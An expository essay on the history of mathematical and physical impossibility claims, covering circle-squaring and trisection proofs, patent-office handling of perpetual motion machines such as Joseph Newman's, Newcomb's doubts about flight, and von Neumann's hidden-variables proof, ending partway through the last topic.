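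Huygens also argued that the absence of an f would rule out only Gregory's method of finding the area, and that another might work. Gregory answered in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society that any algebraic formula F for the area of a sector would itself be an f. His derivation has a gap, but Lützen shows that the conclusion is right. When the sector is cut in half, each half has an inner triangle of area I₂/2 and an outer figure of area C₂/2, so if F works for every sector, F(I₂/2, C₂/2) = S/2. Enlarging the half-sector until its area doubles also doubles the inner and outer areas, so F(I₂, C₂) = S, which is also F(I₁, C₁).

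This works only if a single formula is supposed to serve all sectors. The most important disagreement was about whether Gregory had also excluded an algebraic formula for the whole circle. He believed he had, apparently because a quarter circle is a sector. Huygens denied that this followed. Wallis agreed with Huygens in a report of November 1668 to Lord Brouncker, the president of the Royal Society, and gave the trisection of a right angle as a parallel.

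The wording of Gregory's theorem made this hard to settle. It states that "the sector" is not an algebraic combination of the triangle and the four-sided figure. This could mean that no single algebraic formula gives the area of every sector, which is true, or that no sector has an area given by an algebraic formula. The second reading would settle the question for the whole circle, but it is false. Lützen describes how to find exceptions. One is a sector of about 171.6 degrees, whose area is exactly half of r² + rc, where r is the radius and c the chord.

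Lützen cannot tell which of the two claims Gregory meant. Gregory's answer to Huygens works only for the weaker claim, but his conclusion about the whole circle needs the stronger one. Wallis added to the confusion by treating "no formula covers all sectors" as equivalent to "some sector has no formula". Much of the quarrel arose because the correspondents had no settled vocabulary for distinguishing "each sector has a formula" from "one formula covers every sector".

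Huygens also accused Gregory of copying an approximation method from him, and the letters about this are more aggressive than those about impossibility. The dispute ended early in 1669, largely because the Royal Society pressed the two men to stop, but the mathematical questions were still open. Huygens had been right about the weaknesses in the proof but wrong to expect an algebraic formula. Gregory's conclusion about the whole circle was true, but it took another two centuries to prove.

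### Leibniz and Newton

Leibniz took up the question in 1675–76 and found a much shorter argument. Suppose one equation of fixed degree related every arc to its sine. Then anyone could divide an angle into n equal parts by finding the arc from its sine, dividing the arc by n, and finding the sine of the result. The degree of the equation needed for this would not depend on n. But the known equation for dividing an angle into n parts has degree n when n is odd (degree 101 for 101 parts, for example), so no fixed degree is enough for every n.

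Leibniz assumed that no equation of lower degree would work, and Lützen doubts that he could have proved this. Leibniz did not publish the argument, but Joseph Saurin and Thomas Fantet de Lagny, whose digits of pi the Academy later used, published variants of it in the 1720s. Leibniz was cautious about the whole circle, writing that he did not see what prevented someone from measuring it exactly.

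Newton's argument, in the *Principia* of 1687, applies to any oval. A ray rotates about a fixed point inside the oval, and a second point moves along the ray so that its distance from the fixed point always equals the area the ray has swept. After each full turn the ray is back where it started, but the swept area has grown by the area of the whole oval. The moving point therefore traces a spiral that crosses any line through the fixed point infinitely many times. If an algebraic equation gave the swept area from the place where the ray cuts the oval, the spiral would be an algebraic curve, and a line can cross such a curve only finitely many times.

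Huygens and Leibniz both thought the theorem false. Huygens proposed a triangle as a counterexample and Leibniz a figure of eight, which was possible because Newton had not defined "oval". A more serious objection is that an equation might hold during a single turn of the ray, which would be enough for most purposes. In the twentieth century, the mathematician Vladimir Arnold showed that this is also impossible for a large class of ovals. Lützen rates Newton's proof as the best of the period but does not think it was complete as Newton gave it.

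Even a complete version of the proof would not settle whether the whole circle can be squared. If the circle has radius 1, the spiral moves outward by pi at every turn. The proof requires only that this amount is not zero, so it would work equally well if pi were 3.

### What the academicians knew in 1775

By the middle of the eighteenth century, the general opinion was that Gregory and, above all, Newton had settled the question for sectors, but that the whole circle was still open. Montucla thought Gregory had settled both, and D'Alembert doubted Newton's rigour. So the admission in the Academy's memoirs for 1701 that geometers lacked an absolute demonstration was still accurate when the Academy voted.

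The academicians also used the old arguments for a new purpose. According to Lützen, the seventeenth-century authors wanted to prove that their own solutions were the best possible. Leibniz had found that pi/4 equals 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 and so on, and an impossibility proof for sectors meant that no finite formula could replace the general version of this series. Condorcet, who wrote the Academy's statement, used the same arguments to discourage amateurs.

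Trisection and doubling the cube, which the printed version of the ban also covered, differed in that many mathematicians believed someone had already proved them impossible. Lützen (2009), in *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, traces this belief to René Descartes, who argued in 1637 that a circle has the same curvature everywhere and so can determine only one point between two ends, whereas each of these problems requires two. In 1754 Montucla gave a better argument, that both problems lead to equations of the third degree, which have three roots, while lines and circles never meet in three points.

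Montucla's argument overlooks that a construction can have many steps. Carl Friedrich Gauss showed in 1801 that ruler and compass can produce a regular polygon with 17 sides, which depends on an equation of degree eight. Two circles do not meet in eight points either, so Montucla's argument would wrongly rule out this construction.

### Lambert, Wantzel and Lindemann

Lambert's proof that pi is irrational, published in 1768, was the first firm result about the whole circle. He showed that the tangent of any nonzero rational number is irrational. Since the tangent of pi/4 is 1, which is rational, pi/4 must be irrational, and so must pi.

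This rules out every fraction proposed as the value of pi, but it does not refute a claim to have constructed pi with a ruler and compass, since many irrational lengths are easy to construct. For instance, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2.

Wantzel published a paper on trisecting the angle and doubling the cube in Paris in 1837, when he was at most 23 and still an engineering student. He translated every construction into a chain of quadratic equations. Finding where two lines meet requires only arithmetic, and finding where a circle meets a line or another circle also requires one square root.

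Math Scholar's *Simple proofs* gives a modern version of the argument. The degree of a number is the lowest degree of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients that has the number as a solution. A fraction has degree 1, √2 has degree 2, and the cube root of 2 has degree 3. Each new square root in a construction either leaves the degree of the number system reached so far unchanged or doubles it. Every length that a ruler and compass can produce therefore has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two.

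To trisect an angle of 60 degrees, one has to construct an angle of 20 degrees, and therefore a length equal to cos 20°. For any angle A,

cos 3A = 4cos³A − 3cos A.

Put A = 20° and write x for cos 20°. Since cos 60° is 1/2, this gives 4x³ − 3x = 1/2, or

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

If this cubic could be factored, one factor would have to be linear, and the equation would have a rational root p/q. With p/q in lowest terms, p must divide 1 and q must divide 8, so the only candidates are ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and ±1/8. None of them is a root. So cos 20° has degree 3, and because 3 does not divide any power of two, cos 20° cannot be constructed with ruler and compass. A 60° angle therefore cannot be trisected with these tools, which proves that no ruler-and-compass method trisects every angle.

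Doubling the cube requires the cube root of 2, which also has degree 3. Squaring the circle took longer because pi is not the root of any obvious equation, so there was no degree to calculate. Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that pi is transcendental, meaning that it satisfies no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Numbers that do satisfy such an equation are called algebraic. Charles Hermite had shown in 1873 that e, the base of natural logarithms, is transcendental. Lindemann extended his method to prove that e raised to any nonzero algebraic exponent is transcendental, even when the exponent is imaginary.

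The rest follows from Euler's formula, by which e to the power iπ equals −1. Since −1 is algebraic, Lindemann's theorem implies that iπ is not. If pi were algebraic, iπ would be too, because i is algebraic (i² = −1) and the product of two algebraic numbers is algebraic. So pi must be transcendental. A square equal in area to a circle of radius 1 has sides of length √π, and constructing that length with ruler and compass would show that pi is algebraic. Lindemann had therefore ruled out both the ruler-and-compass construction and the algebraic formula that Gregory and Huygens had argued about.

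### The neglect of Wantzel

Lindemann became famous at once, but hardly anyone noticed Wantzel's paper for a hundred years, even though it had appeared in one of the world's two leading mathematical journals. Lützen found only one reference to the proof in nineteenth-century writing on the classical problems, in Julius Petersen's 1871 doctoral thesis, written in Danish. Felix Klein, who lectured on these problems and knew a good deal of history, seems never to have heard of it. Wantzel's name came back into general use only after Florian Cajori published an account of his life in 1918.

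The proof did have a gap. Wantzel combined his chain of n quadratic equations into one polynomial of degree 2ⁿ and had to show that it could not be factored. He proved that any polynomial sharing one root with it must share them all, and wrongly took this to be sufficient. For example, any polynomial with rational coefficients that has one of the roots of (x² − 2)², √2 and −√2, also has the other, yet (x² − 2)² can be factored. Petersen supplied the missing step in an 1877 textbook. He showed that Wantzel's polynomial must be a constant times a power of some polynomial that cannot be factored, and that the degree of this second polynomial divides 2ⁿ and is therefore also a power of two.

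Wantzel also stated that the equation for trisecting an angle cannot be factored whenever the sine of the angle is algebraic. A right angle, whose sine is 1, is a counterexample.

These problems don't explain why the proof was neglected, because nobody complained about them. According to Lützen (2019), in *The history of mathematical impossibility*, no one seems to have noticed the gap until Robin Hartshorne pointed it out in 2000. Lützen considers the proof unnecessarily complicated and suspects that he is one of the few mathematicians who have worked through all of it.

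In the 2009 article he puts most of the blame on what mathematicians then counted as a result. They thought of mathematics as finding solutions, and they saw a proof that a problem has none as only a comment on the search. In 1801 Gauss claimed that ruler and compass cannot produce regular polygons with certain numbers of sides, including nine, which implies that nobody can trisect an angle of 120 degrees with those tools. Gauss left out the proof for lack of space, and said he mentioned the claim only to save others from wasting their time. By 1900 attitudes had changed so much that David Hilbert, in a lecture on open mathematical problems, counted an impossibility proof as a full solution.

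Lützen also mentions Wantzel's obscurity. Most of his papers were less than a page long, and he died at 33 after years of too much work, coffee and opium. Finally, many people believed there was nothing left to prove. Montucla's widely read history of mathematics treated the impossibility of doubling the cube as something "one proves today", and Gauss's claim about polygons seemed to cover trisection.

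This last reason may deserve more weight than Lützen gives it. Wantzel, though obscure, also published a simplified proof of another impossibility result, that no formula using roots solves the general equation of the fifth degree. That proof became quite well known after a popular algebra textbook reprinted it in 1849. Mathematicians may have treated the two results differently because they knew the fifth-degree theorem was recent and hard, but thought somebody had dealt with trisection long ago.

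### Circle-squaring and trisecting after the proofs

The London mathematician Augustus De Morgan collected the work of circle-squarers and other unorthodox authors in *A Budget of Paradoxes*, published in 1872. He called them "paradoxers", meaning people whose subject, method or conclusion lay outside general opinion. A century after Lambert, one of De Morgan's most persistent correspondents, a Liverpool merchant named James Smith, was still publishing books arguing that pi is exactly 3 1/8, a value Archimedes had excluded.

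Lindemann's theorem made no immediate difference to such people. In 1897 the Indiana House of Representatives voted 67 to 0 for a bill containing a quadrature by Edward Goodwin, a country doctor, who was offering it free to the state's schools. One passage in the bill makes pi equal to 3.2. The bill stated that the *American Mathematical Monthly* had accepted Goodwin's work, which the journal had printed in 1894 at his request. It also stated that scientific bodies had long ago given up these problems as insoluble mysteries, so their refusal to examine solutions made Goodwin's achievement look greater. A Purdue mathematics professor who was visiting the legislature on other business explained the matter to some senators, and the Senate shelved the bill.

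Circle-squaring eventually became rare. *Co dělat, když se objeví třetič* (Dudley, 1985), the Czech version of an essay about what to do when a trisector turns up, describes it as the favourite pursuit of mathematical eccentrics in the nineteenth century but not in the twentieth. Lindemann's proof may not explain the decline, because a proof alone is not enough to stop such attempts. People kept trying to trisect angles after Wantzel's proof, which was 45 years older than Lindemann's, and the American mathematician Underwood Dudley had collected almost 200 of their constructions by 1983. His collection cannot show whether the total number of attempts rose or fell.

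Most of Dudley's trisectors first heard of the problem in a school geometry lesson and thought they had solved it in old age. A retired civil servant in Düsseldorf had spent 12,000 hours on it over 40 years. Several had taken it up because they were told it was impossible, which they understood to mean that nobody had managed it yet or that mathematicians had given up. The Math Doctors' *Frequently Questioned Answers* reproduces a 1996 question that shows the same uncertainty. A seventh-grade mathematics teacher who thought he or she had found a trisection asked whether anyone had proved the task impossible or whether it was just that no one had proved it possible. MAA (2009), a news item from the Mathematical Association of America, reports that Dudley advised future teachers never to mention the subject in class, because one of the students would make it a life's work.

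Some trisection constructions are good approximations. The president of an American university published one in 1933 that amounts to the formula sin(A/3) = sin A/(2 + cos A). It is exact for a right angle, and for 60 degrees it gives about 20.27 degrees instead of 20. That error is hard to see in a drawing, which helps explain why trisectors trust their diagrams more than a page of algebra they cannot follow. A man in Guyana told Dudley that a simplified version of the impossibility proof had almost shaken his faith, but that he had then received a revelation. Dudley found, as the Paris Academy had, that pointing out the error hardly ever worked, and he advises against asking trisectors for a written proof because they will send one.

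The theorem saves work for the people who receive these papers. In the 1990s *delta-K*, a journal for mathematics teachers in Alberta, printed a student's trisection. Stone (1997), in *Examining the Impossible*, could reply that ruler and compass give only arithmetic and square roots, which are not enough to trisect an angle of 60 degrees. But a theorem helps only those who know it and are willing to rely on it. Another of Dudley's trisectors had a certificate from a professor of mathematics who had checked his work carefully and found no mistake.

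In 1951 an 82-year-old man in Detroit sent two trisections, one using only a ruler, to about a hundred universities, institutions and eminent people. More than 60 replied. The National Academy of Sciences told him there was nothing to discuss, since the problem had been solved once and for all. Albert Einstein wrote that he had too many letters to answer. Chicago would examine the constructions only for a fee to cover the lost time.

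## Patent offices and perpetual motion

Unlike the Paris Academy, which stopped examining perpetual motion proposals in 1775, a patent office has to examine every application filed in proper form with the fee, give reasons for a refusal, and defend them if the applicant appeals. But it has better grounds for refusing perpetual motion than the Academy had, because physicists have had an exact law of conservation of energy since the 1840s.

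### Conservation of energy

Hermann von Helmholtz, a Prussian army doctor, set out the law in an essay of 1847, *On the Conservation of Force*. He took the failure of perpetual motion as his starting point and assumed that no combination of bodies can go on producing work out of nothing. Suppose some bodies yield more work in moving from arrangement A to arrangement B by one route than it takes to bring them back by another. Anyone could repeat the round trip and collect the surplus each time, which the assumption rules out. The work must therefore be the same by every route, so each arrangement has a definite store of work, V, now called potential energy. Whatever a body loses from this store it gains in motion. For a body of mass m and speed v,

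½mv² + V = constant.

Helmholtz went on to apply the principle to heat, electricity and magnetism.

Helmholtz derived the conservation of energy from the impossibility of perpetual motion, but refusing a patent on perpetual motion because of that law is not circular, since the law has many other consequences that people can measure. The Manchester brewer James Joule stirred water with paddles, stirred mercury, and rubbed iron plates together. In 1850 he reported that heating a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took between about 772 and 775 foot-pounds of work, whichever method he used. If work could appear from nothing, there would be no reason for these figures to agree. Every such result supports Helmholtz's starting assumption. According to a public physics talk from UC Davis, relativity, nuclear energy and quantum mechanics have all fitted the law, and no confirmed experiment has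 violated it.

The law review note *In Re Newman* (Kramer, 1988) distinguishes several things called perpetual motion. A machine that gives out more energy than it takes in violates the first law of thermodynamics, conservation of energy. A machine that draws heat from a single source and turns all of it into work conserves energy but violates the second law. Motion that merely continues, like the current in a superconductor, is possible but delivers no useful output.

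### The American rules

The US patent statute does not mention perpetual motion, though many people believe that US law bars it by name. Congress has barred patents on atomic weapons in that way. The statute offers a patent for any "new and useful" process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, according to *2107.01 General Principles Governing Utility Rejections* (2022), a section of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) manual for examiners. A machine that cannot do what its inventor claims is "inoperative", and so not useful. BlueIron IP's *How does the USPTO handle "incredible" or "wholly inoperative" inventions?* quotes the manual's rule that partial success is enough to avoid this kind of rejection, so a machine that works badly can still pass.

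The USPTO's *2107.02 Procedural Considerations Related to Rejections for Lack of Utility* (2022) directs examiners to start by presuming that the applicant's statement of what the invention does is true. To reject the application for lack of utility, an examiner must make a prima facie case that a person of ordinary skill in the field would more likely than not disbelieve the statement. This requires written reasoning, support for the facts relied on, and an evaluation of the evidence on file. The burden then shifts to the applicant, who may respond with evidence or argument, and the examiner decides on the preponderance of everything submitted.

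An examiner can make the case against a perpetual motion machine in a few lines by pointing out that the claimed output contradicts thermodynamics. Kramer cites a 1903 Patent Office ruling that allowed examiners to reject such a claim without searching for earlier inventions. In *Chilowsky* (1956), a court went further and held that only "very clear evidence" can overcome the presumption against such a machine. The manual is more careful, and under it examiners may not start by presuming an invention incredible. They may reach that conclusion only after looking at the applicant's evidence.

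The statute also lets the Office demand a working model. Examiners seldom need one to decide whether an invention works, but the manual makes an exception for perpetual motion, which may be where the belief in a ban comes from. IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011) overstates the practice when it says that the Office will not begin examining such an application until it has a prototype. In the best-known case, the Office had rejected the application twice and a board had confirmed the rejection before any examiner demanded a model.

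### Joseph Newman's energy machine

That case began on 18 August 1980, when Joseph Newman, an inventor from Lucedale, Mississippi, applied for a patent on a generator. A year later he retitled it "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes a machine much like an ordinary electric motor, except for its coil. Depending on the model, a magnet of 90 to 500 pounds turned inside or beside a coil of copper wire weighing up to 9,200 pounds. In one model the wire was 55 miles long. Dry batteries supplied the current. Newman believed that matter consists of spinning "gyroscopic particles" and that his machine released some of them, converting mass into energy according to E = mc².

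Newman denied that his invention was a perpetual motion machine, claiming that its energy came from the mass of its copper coil. This defence was better than it sounds. A nuclear power station also delivers far more energy than its operators put in, and it breaks no physical law because its fuel loses mass. Converting one microgram of copper entirely into energy would yield about 25 kilowatt-hours, so the loss would be too small to notice by weighing the coil.

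The Patent Office's appeal board rejected the application in November 1982. It did not doubt that a skilled worker could build the motor from Newman's description, but held that the motor could not be more than 100 per cent efficient. If it were, its owner could feed part of the output back into the input and run it forever. The board held that the examiner had only to point out the conflict with known principles. It was then up to Newman to show either that there was no conflict or that the principles were wrong. He had tried to do the first, but had given no evidence that his machine converted any mass. According to the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), Newman had demonstrated a model at the board's hearing, and the board did not mention it in its decision. (The Federal Circuit is the court that hears appeals in US patent cases.)

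Newman sued, and the district court appointed William Schuyler, a former Commissioner of Patents, as special master to investigate. In September 1984 Schuyler reported that he had found no support for Newman's theory, but "overwhelming" evidence of a prototype whose output exceeded its input, and no factual evidence to the contrary. He concluded that Newman should get his patent if he met the other legal requirements. Schuyler had seen several reports of tests, at universities and elsewhere, that appeared to show a surplus. The opposing evidence included an affidavit from an employee of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, stating that such a result was "impossible". Kramer adds that a NASA physicist who had volunteered to help the Patent Office became convinced that the machine worked, and may have swayed Schuyler.

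Schuyler in effect treated the test reports as facts and conservation of energy as an opinion. But the law rests on far more measurements than Newman had, many of them made under better conditions, so an error in a few readings from an unusual machine was a much more likely explanation. The district judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, rejected Schuyler's finding because it contradicted conservation of energy, but he did not decide the case on that basis. He sent the application to a second examiner, who refused it again and ordered Newman to submit three working models to the Bureau of Standards. Newman declined, arguing that he had already demonstrated one, and in October 1985 Jackson ordered him to hand over his machine.

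The terms of the test led to another appeal. The Patent Office wanted the machine for at least seven months. Newman was to deliver it before anyone had designed the tests, only the Office would know the plan in advance, and he could not bring an expert. The Bureau could dismantle or destroy the machine after notifying him. Jackson cut the period to thirty days and allowed Newman an extra observer, but he let the Bureau disable the machine without giving notice. The Federal Circuit's *In re Newman* (1986) upheld the decision to hold more tests because such a device naturally raises doubts about whether it works.

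The appeal judges would not let the Bureau destroy the machine. According to Kramer, they reasoned that taking it apart might show how it worked, but that the Patent Office "is not a guarantor of scientific theory" and only had to find out whether it worked. They were also troubled that Bureau employees had criticised the machine before the Bureau had tested it. Kramer welcomes the ruling because a real inventor might otherwise lose a patent merely because officials could not explain the invention. Examiners can still reject a machine that does not work.

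### The tests

Newman delivered one machine to the Bureau in January 1986. On 10 February he set it up, connecting 116 nine-volt batteries and grounding it to a wall outlet, and started it by hand. Robert Hebner, the physicist in charge, asked him where to measure the output, and Newman's lawyer advised him not to answer. Hebner decided to measure it across the coil because the lawyer had earlier sent a description of a fluorescent tube lit in that position as an example of useful output.

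*Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986) describes the method. The Bureau connected a resistor across the coil and compared the power the resistor received with the power the machine drew from the batteries. Newman's claim required the efficiency, the ratio of output to input, to exceed 100 per cent. The current came in sharp pulses, with peaks up to about ten times the effective average, and many types of instrument give wrong readings with such a current. This may account for some of the surpluses others had measured. The Bureau therefore used two wattmeters for the input and three separate methods for the output.

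The measured efficiency ranged from 27 to 77 per cent. The highest readings came from an arrangement of resistors that always overstated the output. After correction, the range was 27 to 67 per cent, with an uncertainty of four to six percentage points. IPWatchdog's figure of 87 per cent does not appear in the report. Some of the Bureau's choices favoured Newman. Sparks burned the insulating tape on the rotating switch, which lowered the efficiency, so the staff kept replacing the tape. They also used a filter that understated the input by up to 3 per cent.

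Efficiency rose as the resistance fell, from about 30 per cent at 400,000 ohms to between 40 and 67 per cent at 50,000 ohms. The Bureau went no lower because the machine vibrated more at low resistance and might have been damaged, so the tests do not show how efficient it would have been at, say, 20,000 ohms. Newman raised no objection to the test plan when the Bureau sent it to him in March. Although he had won the right to attend the tests, neither he nor a representative did so.

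Newman's witnesses raised other objections at the trial in December 1986. Roger Hastings, a physicist, testified that the machine produced high-frequency "back spikes" of current that might recharge its batteries. Newman's side argued that the Bureau had suppressed this effect by grounding the machine and filtering the signal, though Newman himself had grounded it. Hastings and two engineers who had invested with Newman described exhausted batteries that recovered after running the machine. The Bureau had not measured battery life, but Hebner and colleagues had found that the input power above 8,000 cycles per second was less than 3 per cent of the power below that frequency. They had also confirmed that net power flowed from the batteries into the machine, so the machine was not charging them.

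The district court ruled against Newman in February 1988, holding that the machine did not do what he claimed and that his application did not explain how anyone could make it do so. Judge Jackson wrote that, at best, the evidence suggested the machine ran longer on dry batteries than other motors, though those motors might not be comparable. Newman had not sought a patent for longer battery life. Jackson also inferred from Newman's lack of cooperation that he had expected the tests to go badly.

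The Federal Circuit upheld the judgment in July 1989, almost nine years after the application. According to the central passage of its opinion, quoted by IPWatchdog, the laws of thermodynamics "do not brook contradiction", but a court should stay open to the possibility that a surprising result has an explanation consistent with those laws. The test had failed to produce the result, so there was nothing to explain. The judges also held that Newman had objected to the test methods too late.

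A physicist could have predicted this outcome in 1980, but the tests gave the courts an answer to Schuyler's report, which another statement that the machine was impossible would not have done. The tests also allowed the judges to avoid ruling on gyroscopic particles. Nicole's tables of polygons had served a similar purpose for the Paris Academy.

### Cold fusion and repeated applications

Mitchell Swartz's application concerned cold fusion, the claimed fusion of hydrogen nuclei at around room temperature. Cold fusion would not violate conservation of energy, because fusion releases energy. Seymore (2011) explains in *Patently Impossible* that critics object because, under nuclear physics, fusion requires temperatures of millions of degrees. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Swartz*, the examiner cited publications showing that cold fusion results were irreproducible and found Swartz's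 own evidence insufficient.

The Federal Circuit's *In Re Mitchell R. Swartz* (2000) affirmed the refusal of a cold fusion patent because Swartz had not shown that the invention worked and had not adequately described how to make and use it. Failed replications are weaker evidence of impossibility than the laws of thermodynamics, but they were enough here because the examiner only had to give specialists good reason to doubt the claim, not prove cold fusion impossible. Swartz then had to overcome that doubt. Scientists who review the whole field have a different task, and a refused patent does not settle the matter for them.

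Swartz kept applying for patents. IPBiz's *CAFC in In re SWARTZ* (2018) quotes a later judgment about an application whose main claims were nearly identical to those the court had rejected in 2000. The judges relied on collateral estoppel, which prevents someone from litigating the same issue twice. The issue must be identical, it must have been argued in the earlier case and necessary to the judgment, and the person must have had a full and fair chance to argue it. Wolters Kluwer's *Patent case* reports that in July 2018 the same court also upheld the dismissal of a suit in which Swartz had challenged the rejection of six applications. The result is close to the limit on appeals that Bailly had wanted for the Paris Academy.

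Such appeals are uncommon, and the applicants generally lose. The Federal Circuit's *In Re Speas* (2008) begins with a short explanation of the second law of thermodynamics before upholding a patent refusal. Weintraub's *Can a Patent Violate the Laws of Chemistry and Physics?* describes a 2021 case in which the inventors attributed their results to quantum entanglement and lost because they lacked scientific support.

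### Britain and Europe

British law requires an invention to be capable of industrial application, and a machine that cannot work fails this test. In *Blacklight Power* (2008), the High Court considered how sure the Patent Office has to be that an invention cannot work before refusing a patent. The applicant was an American company whose founder, Randell Mills, believed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can drop below its lowest accepted energy level and release energy. The company's applications depended on this theory, which contradicts standard quantum mechanics. The Patent Office official who heard the case had asked whether the theory was more likely than not to be true, decided that it was not, and refused the applications.

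Mr Justice Floyd held that this was the wrong test. If there is substantial doubt about a theory, the Office should ask whether the theory has a reasonable prospect of turning out to be valid after a full investigation at trial, with expert witnesses. A theory that is probably false can meet that standard, but a mere hope that something might turn up is not enough. Floyd sent the applications back, and in 2009 the Office refused them under the new test.

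The standard is lower because the two possible mistakes have different remedies. If the Office wrongly grants a patent, someone who objects can ask a court to revoke it, and the court can hear experts and have them cross-examined. An applicant whom the Office wrongly refuses may never get such a hearing. This argument is good for theories that are really in dispute. It does not help an applicant whose machine simply creates energy, because no foreseeable expert evidence would give the claim a reasonable prospect of success.

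The European Patent Office also has no separate ban on perpetual motion machines. Its guidelines cite them as an example of inventions that conflict with well-established physical laws, and the objection depends on how the applicant words the claim. If the applicant claims that the machine will run forever or produce surplus energy, the examiner objects that it has no industrial application. If the applicant claims only an arrangement of parts, the examiner objects that the application does not explain how to achieve the promised result. In a 2001 decision on low-temperature fusion, T 541/96, one of the office's appeal boards held that the more an invention contradicts accepted knowledge, the more technical information the applicant must supply.

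New Zealand's patent office, IPONZ, uses Newman's case as an example in its guidelines. It also warns examiners there that applications may describe perpetual motion machines by other names, such as "over-unity devices".

### Mistakes in both directions

Some impossible machines do get patents. In 2002 the US office granted one for a "motionless electromagnetic generator", described in the patent as putting out more power than it took in, and in 2005 it granted another for a spacecraft driven by an antigravity effect. Gene Quinn, the patent lawyer behind IPWatchdog, told a reader that inventors who believe they have perpetual motion can obtain a patent if they leave those words out of the claims and the description, provided that the device is new and not obvious. This is possible because the office presumes that applicants are telling the truth. An unusual arrangement of magnets and coils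 may be new and may do something useful, such as turn a wheel.

A patent on a perpetual motion machine gives its owner no control over anything other people are likely to want to build, so the main danger is to investors. Kramer mentions a fraud case over shares in a company that was supposedly about to sell a motor needing no fuel. A patent makes that kind of story easier to believe. As early as 1872, the Patent Office rejected a machine that was supposed to gain power and gave protecting its own prestige as one reason.

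Concern about embarrassment also led the US office to start the Sensitive Application Warning System in 1994. Examiners flagged applications that might attract unwelcome publicity and needed their superiors' approval to grant them. Lists of subjects to flag, which later became public, included perpetual motion and room-temperature superconductors. The office did not tell applicants that it had flagged their applications. It ended the programme in March 2015, a few months after lawyers obtained documents about it, and said that the system had brought little benefit. A second look at a surprising claim is reasonable, but these applicants could not answer a concern they did not know about. Under the ordinary procedure, the examiner sets out a prima facie case in writing so that the applicant can respond.

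Examiners also appear to have refused sound inventions. Seymore argues that the test for whether an invention works depends on what examiners find believable, which counts against new fields and those with a history of failure. He also argues that refusals continue long after scientists have changed their minds. His main examples are treatments for baldness and cancer. The USPTO's list of inventions refused as incredible includes both a method of restoring hair growth and a perpetual motion machine. According to IPWatchdog, such rejections of hair-growth inventions were once common, and examiners withdrew them when applicants produced enough evidence that hair had grown.

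Some applicants had to go to court. The Federal Circuit's *In Re Joyce A. Cortright* (1999) concerned a method of treating baldness with Bag Balm, an ointment for cows' udders. The Patent Office had found it incredible that the ointment could restore hair growth. The judges overturned that finding but upheld the refusal of another claim, which rested on an unproven explanation of how it worked.

No law of nature prevents hair from growing back. Examiners who rejected baldness treatments were relying on a long record of quack remedies, which is the weakest ground for calling something impossible. The USPTO now tells examiners that earlier failures to treat a disease are not enough on their own to reject a treatment. No comparable example exists of a machine that produced surplus energy and was wrongly refused a patent. This is fairly good evidence that the refusals were correct, because an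 inventor who is refused a patent can still build and use the invention, and the owner of a working machine could have sold the electricity.

Seymore would drop the separate test of whether an invention works and rely on the requirement that applicants explain how to make and use it, with more weight on working examples. Examiners would then focus on what the applicant has done rather than on whether the claim seems believable. Newman's case suggests that they would still face the hardest part of the job, which is checking the applicant's evidence. He had working examples and favourable test reports, and a national laboratory needed three months of careful measurement to show that they were wrong.

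## Impossibility claims in physics that fell: hidden variables and five-fold crystals

Some impossibility claims by eminent scientists have turned out to be wrong, though nobody has overturned the case against perpetual motion. In his September 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry a man would require some new metal or some new force. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing surface. Newcomb therefore expected a watchmaker to build the first successful flyer, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

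The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that flight gets harder as machines get bigger. The size at which flight becomes impossible depends on how light and strong engines and wings can be, and Newcomb was guessing about that. Lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast.

Newcomb mentioned in the same article that mathematicians had proved the circle could not be squared. He had no such proof about flight, and relied partly on the fact that people had long tried to fly and failed. Yet in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, he wrote of a "demonstration" that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would let people fly long distances. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage from 22 October 1903 in which he asked how a flyer could ever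 stop, since an aeroplane that slows down begins to fall. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight eight weeks later, a little over two years after the magazine article. Their working machine was enough to show that Newcomb's engineering estimates were wrong.

### Von Neumann's proof of 1932

The case against hidden variables in quantum mechanics looked much stronger. Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Hidden variables would be further properties of a system that, if known, would let us predict each result exactly. Physicists had already explained the behaviour of gases similarly, by averaging over the motions of unseen molecules. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a book that gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis and included a proof that hidden variables could not be added to the theory as it stood.

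The premise that later caused trouble is about averages. For any two measurable quantities R and S, von Neumann required the average of their sum, over a large collection of systems, to equal the sum of their averages:

Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

This is trivial if an experimenter can measure R and S together, because the two results for each system can be added. But von Neumann also required it for quantities that nobody can measure together.

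Spin is the simplest example. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and a measurement of its spin along any direction gives either +1 or −1, in suitable units. Nobody can measure the spin along two perpendicular directions x and y at once, because each measurement requires the magnet in the apparatus to point a different way. Quantum mechanics still defines their sum, by adding the matrices σx and σy that represent them. Each of these matrices gives 1 when squared, and σxσy = −σyσx, so

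(σx + σy)² = σx² + σy² + σxσy + σyσx = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2

The experimenter measures the sum by turning the magnet halfway between x and y and multiplying the result, +1 or −1, by √2. The measurement must therefore give +√2 or −√2.

If hidden variables exist, there could be a group of electrons that have the same values for all of them. Every measurement on this group would have a fixed result, so the average would equal that result. Von Neumann's premise would then require ±√2 to equal the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1. Such a sum can only be 2, 0 or −2, so the premise rules out any such group, and therefore hidden variables.

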